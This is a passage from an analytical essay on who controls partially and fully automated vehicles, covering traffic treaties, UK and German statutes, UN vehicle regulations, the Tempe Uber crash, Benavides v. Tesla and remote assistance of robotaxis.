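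Eleven people's opinions can't show what training would achieve. The results from the Swedish track give some support to the sceptical examiners, since classroom instruction there did not stop drivers from waiting for the car to act. Their recommendation also has a consequence that carmakers would resist. SAE requires the person to monitor the driving at Level 2, so a car that did not depend on monitoring would have to be a Level 1 car that keeps the driver busy, or a Level 3 car that can drive unmonitored for a while.

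### The feeling of control

People can also be wrong about how much control they have. Psychologists use *sense of agency* for the feeling that one's own action is causing what happens. *Perceived control* is a belief about what one could make happen, which a person can hold while doing nothing. A robotaxi passenger with a stop button may have perceived control throughout the trip without any sense of agency.

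An *illusion of control* is perceived control that exceeds actual control. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets and later asked how much they would sell them for. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although choosing did not improve their chances of winning.

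According to one widely held account, the sense of agency arises when the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the result feels like one's own doing. Automation interferes with this because a person who isn't acting has no action to base the prediction on.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues varied how much of the work a computer did in flying a simulated aircraft that had to avoid obstacles. As automation increased, participants rated their own control lower. They also judged the interval between their action and its effect to be longer. Many psychologists take this as an indirect sign of weaker agency, because people tend to perceive their own actions and the results as close together in time. Others dispute that interpretation, but in this study the interval judgments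 agreed with the participants' ratings.

Assistance doesn't always weaken the feeling of control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), Wen Wen and colleagues had people steer a dot to a target with key presses. In trials where the computer ignored wrong presses, participants had less influence over the dot but felt more in control, apparently because it went where they wanted. In a later study of driving, *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021), Wen and colleagues found that help with slowing down made it easier to improve people's driving without weakening their feeling of control.

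A driver can therefore feel in control of the car when she is not. Suppose an emergency system disconnects the steering wheel and swerves left to avoid a pedestrian, just as the driver turns the wheel left. The car moves as she intended, when she intended, so she feels that she avoided the pedestrian, but the car would have swerved left whatever she did. She may also overestimate her reactions and pay less attention on the next trip.

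The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were able to control the car but apparently did not feel in control of it. Their steering and brakes worked, and the researchers had told them that they could override the car at any time, so they had the same means of control as the drivers who steered around the obstacle. Nobody measured their sense of agency, but nearly all of them treated the obstacle as something for the car to deal with.

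Carmakers have a commercial reason to care more about the driver's feeling of control than about whether the driver actually has it, since people are more likely to use a system that makes them feel in control. Some ways of strengthening the feeling also help people exercise real control. In aircraft simulations by Berberian and colleagues, published in 2018, short messages about what the system was about to do made people more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. A similar message in a car could give the driver time to object. If the driver had no way or no time to object, the message would only make the car's decision feel more like the driver's own.

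## Control in traffic law, vehicle regulation and the courts

Drivers have legal duties whether or not they feel in control, and the law uses the word control in at least three ways. Statutes can make control a duty by requiring drivers to keep their cars under control. Courts treat control as a fact when they have to decide whether someone was the driver. Regulators can also require control as a property of the vehicle, for example by requiring it to check that its driver is able to take over. The man at Williston had a duty to control his car, and by almost any legal test he was the driver, but no federal standard required the car to check that he was paying attention.

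### The duty in the Vienna Convention

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a UN treaty usually called the Vienna Convention, sets rules of the road that its member states follow in their own law. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Article 13 also requires the driver to actually have the vehicle under control, taking proper care and staying ready for any manoeuvre the situation requires. The driver must be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop.

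These two articles match the two sides of the argument about Williston. The United States belongs to an older treaty, the Geneva Convention of 1949, but the Vienna wording still helps describe the crash. The driver arguably satisfied Article 8, because his steering and brakes worked and he could have used them. He did not satisfy Article 13, because a person who isn't paying attention to the road is in no position to carry out the manoeuvre it requires.

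Carmakers worried early on about Article 8, which requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records a proposal from their international association, OICA, after discussions about whether driver assistance was compatible with this duty. An amendment addressing the issue took effect in 2016. It allows drivers to transfer driving tasks to a system that meets UN vehicle regulations, or that they can override or switch off, according to CLEPA's *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*.

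The option of an override means that drivers have control if they can take over, even if they are not ready to do so. The amendment made driver assistance lawful but did not relieve drivers of their duty to pay attention.

*New Technologies and Old Treaties* sets out one reading of the conventions, in which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so some automated vehicles would have none. The member states avoided choosing a reading by adding Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022. Under the text given in the UK Government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), a vehicle using an automated driving system counts as having a driver if the system complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on its operation.

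Article 34bis treats the requirement for a driver as met, but it does not make the software a driver or say who takes over the driver's duties. It leaves the rest to each country. Its effect is limited to that country's territory, so a driverless car that is lawful in one member state gains no right to drive into another. The United Nations explains that the provision does not apply to systems that only influence how a vehicle is driven, the treaty's phrase for driver assistance, so someone using Autopilot keeps all of a driver's duties.

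The amendment also added some of the engineers' vocabulary to the treaty. According to the text in Tractatenblad (2021), the Dutch government's treaty series, an automated driving system exercises "dynamic control", meaning it carries out all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the vehicle. This is essentially J3016's dynamic driving task, so a passenger who tells a robotaxi which street to go to doesn't have dynamic control.

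The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body responsible for the Convention, also adopted a resolution in September 2018 with non-binding recommendations on highly and fully automated vehicles. In 2021, an expert group began work on a separate legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, intended to complement the 1949 and 1968 conventions. This work is distinct from the UN's technical regulations, which set the conditions for approving vehicles.

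### The fact that makes someone a driver

American drink-driving laws often apply to anyone who drives or is in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. That phrase lets the police act before a drunk person sets off. It also means courts have to decide whether someone asleep in a parked car is in control of it.

Courts have disagreed about whether a person asleep in a stationary car is in control of it. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), police found a man asleep in the driver's seat of a car on the side of a road, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. Maryland's highest court held that he was not in actual physical control. It considered, among other things, whether the engine was running, where the key was, whether the person was awake, and whether the car was legally parked. The judges wanted to distinguish people who use a car as shelter from people who are about to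 drive it.

In *State v. Fleck* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whom police had found asleep in the driver's seat of his car, parked at his apartment building. The engine was cold and the keys were in the console between the seats. The court found it sufficient that he was close to the controls and had the means to set the car in motion.

The Minnesota court treated control as a capability, whereas the Maryland court also considered what the person was using the car for. Neither court required the person to be influencing the car's movement, so neither test includes the engineer's feedback loop. Merat and colleagues would classify both sleepers as out of the loop, but that would not help either of them in court. The law is intended to prevent future danger, which a drunk person who wakes up beside the controls may cause.

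Automation makes the capability test harder to apply. Suppose a drunk woman falls asleep in the driver's seat of a privately owned Level 4 car as it takes her home. Under J3016, she is a passenger. But she can still reach the steering wheel, so a court that followed the Minnesota reasoning could find her in actual physical control. She would probably be safe from prosecution if she were in the back of a robotaxi. One solution is to disable the controls for the trip, which would remove both the legal problem and the danger that she might try to drive.

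An older dispute about the meaning of "driving" involved cruise control. In *State v. Packin* (1969), heard by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court, Milton Packin appealed his conviction for driving at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. He said that he had set his cruise control, repaired that morning, to 50 mph and that the car then "took off". He argued that he was not driving, because the device was regulating the speed, and that he had in any case intended to obey the limit.

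The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving and remains responsible if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. They also held that speeding did not depend on Packin's intention. In *State v. Kremer*, a Minnesota case, a driver had run a flashing signal after his brakes failed without warning and through no negligence of his own. The judges distinguished that case because Kremer had no chance to correct the fault, while Packin only had to touch the brake.

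*Packin* relies on two separate ideas. A person who delegates a task is still the driver, and a driver is responsible for a malfunction that he could have counteracted. The first idea suits Levels 1 and 2, where the motorist still has to supervise. It is harder to apply at Level 3, because the opinion concerns functions that the law requires the motorist to perform. If a statute allows the person to stop watching the speed, the judges' reason for holding him responsible no longer applies. Some legislatures have therefore named another operator. A 2017 Texas law, for instance, treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences.

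### The British and German statutes

Britain and Germany both have statutes for a person who sits at the wheel while the car drives itself. The statutes give this person similar freedoms but label the person in opposite ways.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The second condition excludes every Level 2 system, however well it steers, because the driver is supposed to be watching. Control here means control of the vehicle's motion, which is close to the engineer's sense.

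A person in such a vehicle is a *user-in-charge* if an authorised feature of the right kind is engaged and they are in a position to control the vehicle but are not controlling it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) first proposed the role. Under that proposal, the user-in-charge would not be a driver but would have to be qualified and fit to drive, and their main task would be to operate the vehicle when it left its design domain.

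Under the 2024 Act, being in a position to exercise control no longer makes someone responsible for how the car drives, as it did in the sleeping-driver cases. That person, called the user-in-charge, has immunity from offences that arise from the manner of driving, but keeps duties such as insuring the car. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The immunity can end if the car issues a transition demand, a request for the person to take over, and the person fails to do so in the time allowed. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

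Since 2017, section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act has provided that a person who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still a driver, even when not steering by hand. Section 1b allows that driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that the function can no longer be used as intended. A 2021 amendment extended the Act to vehicles that need nobody at the wheel and have a human supervisor elsewhere.

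| | United Kingdom, 2024 Act | Germany, sections 1a and 1b |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the person at the wheel | User-in-charge, who is not controlling the vehicle | Driver |
| May the person stop watching the road? | Yes | Yes, while staying ready to take over |
| What triggers the duty to take over? | A transition demand | A request from the system, or obvious circumstances |
| Who pays the injured first? | The motor insurer, under an Act of 2018 | The vehicle's keeper, regardless of fault, through compulsory insurance |

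The German and British rules differ when the car fails to detect its own failure. If a tyre starts to shred loudly on the motorway while the person at the wheel is reading, and the system issues no demand to take over, the German driver must still do so because the circumstances are obvious. The British scheme relies on the demand, so a user-in-charge who keeps reading appears to keep the immunity. The German rule makes use of whatever the person notices, which may prevent some crashes, but it also invites an argument after each crash about what someone engrossed in a book should have noticed. The British rule makes responsibility clearer, as long as the car can recognise its own limits.

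### Control as a property of the vehicle

Neither statute works unless the car gives the person a fair chance to take over. UN vehicle regulations define what counts as a fair chance. They apply in countries that use *type approval*, where an authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. The United States does not use this system. A model must meet the regulations to be approved, whereas manufacturers assign the controllability ratings in ISO 26262 themselves.

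UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system may run only while the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. It must also keep checking that the driver is available by monitoring at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it detects too few of these signs within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the driver does not respond suitably within another 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

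The demand to take over must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car stops itself, normally starting the manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 m in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 m. The car must keep driving throughout and react to an imminent collision by itself.

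Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance, but the distracted drivers in the earlier example took six seconds on average to take over, and about 9% would need more than ten. The regulation requires the car to stop safely if the driver doesn't take over in time, so the driver's failure need not cause a crash. It therefore relies more on the car's ability to cope without the driver than on the driver being in control.

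UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reported that it would take effect in September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the system must monitor the driver, and the regulation contains no ten-second period in which the car handles everything. The system must prompt a driver who looks away for more than about five seconds, or who takes both hands off the wheel when the system requires them there. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually stops. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

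This goes well beyond what Tesla's software did at Williston. But it still tests where people look and what they touch, and many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track might have passed it.

A broader regulation for automated driving systems is close to becoming law. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and is not limited to lane-keeping on motorways. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations had adopted it. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the responsible working party expected it to take effect in January 2027.

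Legally, the June vote approved only a draft. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls it "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]" and gives the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. That many objections are unlikely after a unanimous vote in which more than half of the parties took part. As of October 2026, the objection period is still running, and no manufacturer can yet obtain an approval under Regulation 185.

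### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her.

The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. A camera recorded Vasquez, but nothing in the car warned her when she looked away. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

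Vasquez meets most legal tests of control. She had working controls within reach, which would satisfy the Minnesota judges, and her job closely resembled the duty in Article 13. She would not have been a user-in-charge under the British definition, because a car does not count as travelling autonomously if a person is meant to monitor the road and be ready to intervene immediately. However, the vehicle did little to help her keep control. She had no support comparable to the monitoring in Regulation 171, although her task was harder than an ordinary driver's.

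The court never had to rule on whether Vasquez, as the safety driver, controlled the car. In 2019, prosecutors said they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Both offences concern a person who creates a danger to others, and neither requires proof that the person was driving. Her conviction therefore rests on her failure to watch the road, which was her job, and does not set a precedent that a safety driver controls the car.

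Criminal law placed all the punishable fault on the operator. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury apportioned fault either. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its weak supervision of operators. A criminal court decides only whether the accused committed an offence, so a guilty plea does not settle how much others contributed. Whether it is fair to blame people whose role gives them so little power is a separate moral question.

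### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two bystanders, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking.

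McGee and the car were each doing part of the driving. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence before trial. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was controlling the speed by pressing the accelerator. The car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. It then detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision.

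McGee testified that he knew it was his responsibility to drive safely and "be in control of the [V]ehicle at all times", but he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed, and he said that nothing had prevented him from acting.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash because he was in control of the car. It noted that one of the plaintiffs' experts had agreed that the operator of a Level 2 vehicle is in control of it and responsible for what happens, and that both sides accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tesla also argued that no change to Autopilot would have taken control of the car away from McGee or kept him from reaching for his phone. It added that its emergency braking was not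 designed to respond to the side of a stationary vehicle, and that no other car of that model year could have prevented the collision.

The plaintiffs' case was compatible with McGee being in control. They argued that Tesla's design had made his carelessness foreseeable and more likely, and that Tesla only had to be a substantial cause of the crash, not the main one. McGee could engage Autopilot on a rural road that the manual excluded. He had received 23 "strikeouts" (lockouts for inattention) in three months, and often got around them by stopping, shifting into park and starting again. His hands were on the wheel in the final 20 seconds, so the torque sensor detected no problem. The plaintiffs' experts also said that a warning when the car detected the obstacles would have left time to avoid the crash or reduce the speed of impact.

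The distances in the order make that last claim plausible. The car detected the stop sign from 61 m away, and in the layout that Tesla's expert reconstructed, the Tahoe stood about 42 m beyond the sign. The car was therefore roughly 103 m from the Tahoe when it detected the sign, and a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have needed 90 m to stop. If McGee had taken 2.5 seconds because he was bent over, he would have hit the Tahoe at a little over 30 mph. But this assumes that the system could have recognised the danger reliably enough to sound an alarm, which Tesla disputed. Its expert tested three other manufacturers' cars at night to support Tesla's position.

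Judge Beth Bloom let the main design and warning claims go to trial. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Compliance with industry standards is evidence that a product is sound, but not proof. Tesla had relied on SAE's rule that the driver decides when to use a Level 2 system, but that rule does not establish that the product supports the driver in that role. In effect, the judge treated control as the driver's duty without ruling out the manufacturer's responsibility.

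In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The percentages divide fault for the harm. They would make little sense as shares of control, since McGee had full power to stop the car but was not using it.

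Tesla asked the court to set aside the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

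The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, supports Tesla in the appeal. It argues that a manufacturer should not face punitive damages if it met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and bore less of the fault than somebody else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over the 2019 crash at Delray Beach. The foundation also says the punitive award exceeds the state's cap, which is generally three times the compensation. The award exceeds three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, but not three times the full $129 million, so the division of fault may affect the punitive damages too.

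These arguments are stronger against the $200 million in punitive damages than against the finding of a defect. A company that follows common practice and tries to improve its product deserves less punishment, but it can still sell a design that keeps too few drivers attentive. If the appeals court removes only the punitive damages, the jury's finding that the company was 33% responsible will stand, and so will the principle that a driver's control of a car does not by itself excuse the company that designed it.

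## Control from outside the vehicle

George McGee and Rafaela Vasquez were both sitting behind a steering wheel, so it was at least clear whose conduct the courts should examine. A driverless robotaxi has nobody in that seat, but people elsewhere still influence what it does. A few can drive it over a network, while others can only answer its requests for help or dispatch it.

### Remote driving, remote assistance and dispatching

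J3016 separates these jobs by what the person does to the vehicle. SAE International defines them as follows:

- *Remote driving* means performing some or all of the driving task in real time without sitting at the vehicle's own controls. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate, and can overrule the automated driving system.
- *Remote assistance* means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice when its system meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may propose a new path or set a new task, but the system still does all the driving.
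- *Dispatching* means putting a driverless vehicle into service by switching on its automated driving system. Decisions about where it goes and when it leaves belong here too. A dispatcher can send a car across town but cannot make it change lanes.

A remote driver can be close to the car. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks itself is a remote driver, because they watch for obstacles and can stop the car by releasing the button. They would also be a remote driver if they did this from the back seat.

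Whether a remote person drives a car or only assists it affects the car's SAE level. If the car relies on that person to take over the driving when its system fails, even occasionally, the system is Level 3. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without that person. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) says that Aurora's driverless trucks meet this requirement. If no assistant answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to pull safely off the motorway.

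### A robotaxi at a blocked road

Motional's letter describes how its robotaxis handle problems like a street blocked by a delivery lorry. The car stops and sends the assistance centre a request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant either approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around the obstruction. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is, and the company may send someone to it.

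The table applies the three levels of control to this trip.

| Step | Operational control | Tactical control | Strategic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the lorry and stops | Software | Software | Passenger for the destination, software for the route |
| It sends a request and a proposed plan | Software, which keeps the car still | Undecided | Unchanged |
| The assistant chooses a path around the lorry | Software | Assistant, among the paths the software will accept | Unchanged |
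| The car waits for a gap and drives around | Software | Assistant for the path, software for when and whether to go | Unchanged |
| If the street stays blocked, a dispatcher cancels the trip | Software | Software | Dispatcher |

Nobody outside the car has operational control at any point, but tactical control is divided in the fourth step. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant determined which way the car would go by suggesting a path, and the software determined when to take it, waiting because a cyclist was about to ride across.

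### What the companies disclose

Markey's inquiry began in February 2026. The day after he sent his letters, he questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate hearing. According to The Blaze, Peña said that remote staff "provide guidance" and do not drive the cars. Markey asked whether a human helps the vehicle through difficult driving scenarios, and Peña said yes.

The table combines the companies' letters with the delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

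| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve paths | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
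| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Suggest paths, assess the scene | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception, because its letter says that remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, from a standstill, to move a car out of a bad position. SAE defines this as remote driving, which need not lower the system's level if the car can first reach a safe stop on its own. Tesla's staff can also change a car's destination, which SAE would class as dispatching, so one employee may do all three jobs in a single shift.

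Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but one of its tools comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars receive help. Waymo also keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate it. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Each week, the assistants work a combined 11,760 hours and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Even if the assistants worked without pause, they could give each ride less than two minutes on average. They therefore cannot be watching every trip, which supports Waymo's account of the job. But the average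 does not measure how much depends on a particular answer.

### What a delay costs

At 50 km/h, a remote driver whose video is 300 milliseconds old sees the road from 4.2 metres behind the car's current position. The driver's command also takes time to reach the car. With Motional's figures, the video and command delays total 380 milliseconds, during which the car travels 5.3 metres. Motional's staff do not drive the cars remotely, but the figures show what delays a working network can achieve.

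Suppose a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead. A driver in the car who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 33 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time needs 38 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h.

Delay also makes steering harder, because feedback control works badly with old measurements. A remote driver who is straightening the car sees it still turning after it has straightened, and so tends to steer too far. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Driving slowly reduces the danger, since at Tesla's limit of 10 mph the car moves only 1.3 metres in that time.

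Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving does, since the car is usually stationary or moving slowly and checks the road again before it acts. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be the assistant's thinking time, so the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from the Philippines matters little for a stopped car. Markey's office is more worried about a car that needs advice in sudden danger, though it acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make assistance unsafe. A Level 4 system is supposed to avoid collisions without help, so a car that needed advice that quickly would have a more serious problem than network delay.

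### German and British rules

Under the 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that operates without a driver needs a *technical supervisor*, a person outside it who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor assists the vehicle but is not its driver, and does not have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass the delivery lorry, it must put itself in a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must refuse any that would endanger people.

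A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, but only in approved areas and for a five-year trial period. The remote driver has the legal duties of a driver.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with no user-in-charge. Once the Act is fully in force, a licensed operator, normally a company, will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A car would not count as travelling autonomously if the operator's staff monitored it in order to intervene immediately, even from outside it.

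The 2024 Act did not set up a scheme for remote driving. An older British regulation requires anyone driving to have proper control of the vehicle and a full view of the road ahead, but does not require them to be inside the vehicle. It is unclear whether a row of screens provides such a view. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a company had special permission, and to ban remote driving from abroad.

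At the blocked road, German law specifies which person decides whether the car may cross the line, while British law specifies which organisation must deal with the problem and lets it decide which employee does what. The British approach suits a service like Waymo's, in which requests go to whoever is free. The German approach makes it easier to establish afterwards who made a bad decision, though that person may have had only a few seconds to decide and only the vehicle's own data to rely on.

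### Who controls a truck platoon

In a truck platoon, the driver of the first truck influences the trucks behind from outside, because they follow it automatically, at very short distances to save fuel. Each following truck also has a driver, who is supposed to monitor the system. As part of the Delft project, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) examine who controls such a platoon in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*.

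Calvert and colleagues give the example of a platoon of trucks driving 0.3 seconds apart, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. The driver of a following truck sees little but the truck in front and has no time to react if it brakes hard. They conclude that this driver should not be responsible for the physical movement of the following truck while it is in the platoon.

In another hypothetical case, the following drivers do have time to intervene. John is leading a platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit, so he takes the next one without telling anybody. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow John and are stranded in a provincial town. Their employer fires everyone who arrives late, because any of them could have turned the wheel.

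Calvert and colleagues reject the employer's reasoning. They distinguish *proximal* reasons, such as an intention to steer left now, from *distal* reasons, such as a plan to reach Rotterdam on time. The platoon responded to John's reasons of both kinds. He also understood how it worked and knew that he would have to answer for the route, so he had meaningful human control, in the Delft group's sense, of the whole platoon. A following truck responded to its driver's steering but otherwise carried out John's plan, even where that conflicted with the driver's own. On this analysis, none of the following drivers had meaningful control, and those who reached the port were "lucky" to have steered in time.

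The verdict on the successful drivers is too harsh. A driver in an ordinary truck who does nothing at an exit also misses it, and nobody concludes that drivers who take their exits are merely lucky. A better reason to excuse the drivers who missed the exit is that the system encouraged them to let go of the wheel and then followed a plan that John had hidden from them. This excuse depends on what they could have known, so they would have had much less to complain about if John had announced his detour over the radio.

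Calvert and colleagues propose that a truck should follow the leader only while the leader's plan is compatible with that of the truck's own driver. Under this rule, the trucks behind the leader would have left the platoon automatically at the exit for Rotterdam. The added automation would have given their drivers more control over their route, but not over the steering.

### Whether advice is control

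The robotaxi companies argue that a remote assistant who cannot steer, brake or accelerate does not control the car. In its letter, May Mobility says the onboard system "always remains in control" because it must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. The companies are right about operational control. Remote assistance also has a safety advantage over remote driving, because an assistant who falls asleep or loses the connection leaves the car stopped rather than moving.

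But the power to refuse a manoeuvre is different from the power to choose one. Automatic emergency braking can override a driver who accelerates towards a wall, but few people would conclude that the driver was never in control. May Mobility also says that its assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The software cannot carry out these manoeuvres without approval, so the assistant is giving it permission as well as information.

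The opposing view is that whoever determines what the vehicle does next controls it. This explains why John seems to control the trucks behind him. He is arguably not their remote driver under J3016, which excludes people who merely create conditions that a vehicle's system senses or receives, but he determines where they go more completely than any robotaxi assistant could. Taken literally, this view is too broad, because it also covers the lorry driver who made the robotaxi stop by blocking the street. Control requires at least that the vehicle is set up to act on the person's choice and that a different choice would have led to a different manoeuvre.

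By that test, a robotaxi assistant sometimes has tactical control but often has none. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, and in those cases the assistant controls nothing. At the other extreme, Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The office takes this as evidence against the companies' assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

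One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests a limit to those assurances. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, such as an approaching cyclist. It is much less able to check an assistant's answer when it requested help because its own system was uncertain, so the software's veto is weakest when that answer matters most.

What remote assistants do affects who should be allowed to do the job. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. Markey's office objects to this. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. An assistant needs no knowledge of traffic law to check whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat, but one whose answer determines whether a car passes a school bus needs to know the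 rule that applies on that street. A test on the task itself is better evidence of that knowledge than a licence from either country. Waymo says it already certifies assistants separately for each type of request. In August 2026, an industry consortium issued SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which gives guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wants binding standards and has announced a bill that would cover the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay, and reporting.

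## Control as a condition of moral responsibility

If a remote assistant wrongly tells a robotaxi that it may pass a school bus, and the car hits a child, people will ask whether the assistant is to blame. Philosophers care about control largely because of questions like this. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) starts from two excuses that normally protect people from blame: they couldn't help it, or they didn't know it would happen and nobody could have expected them to know. Most theories of moral responsibility therefore include a *control condition* and an *epistemic condition*, which concerns what the person knew or should have known.

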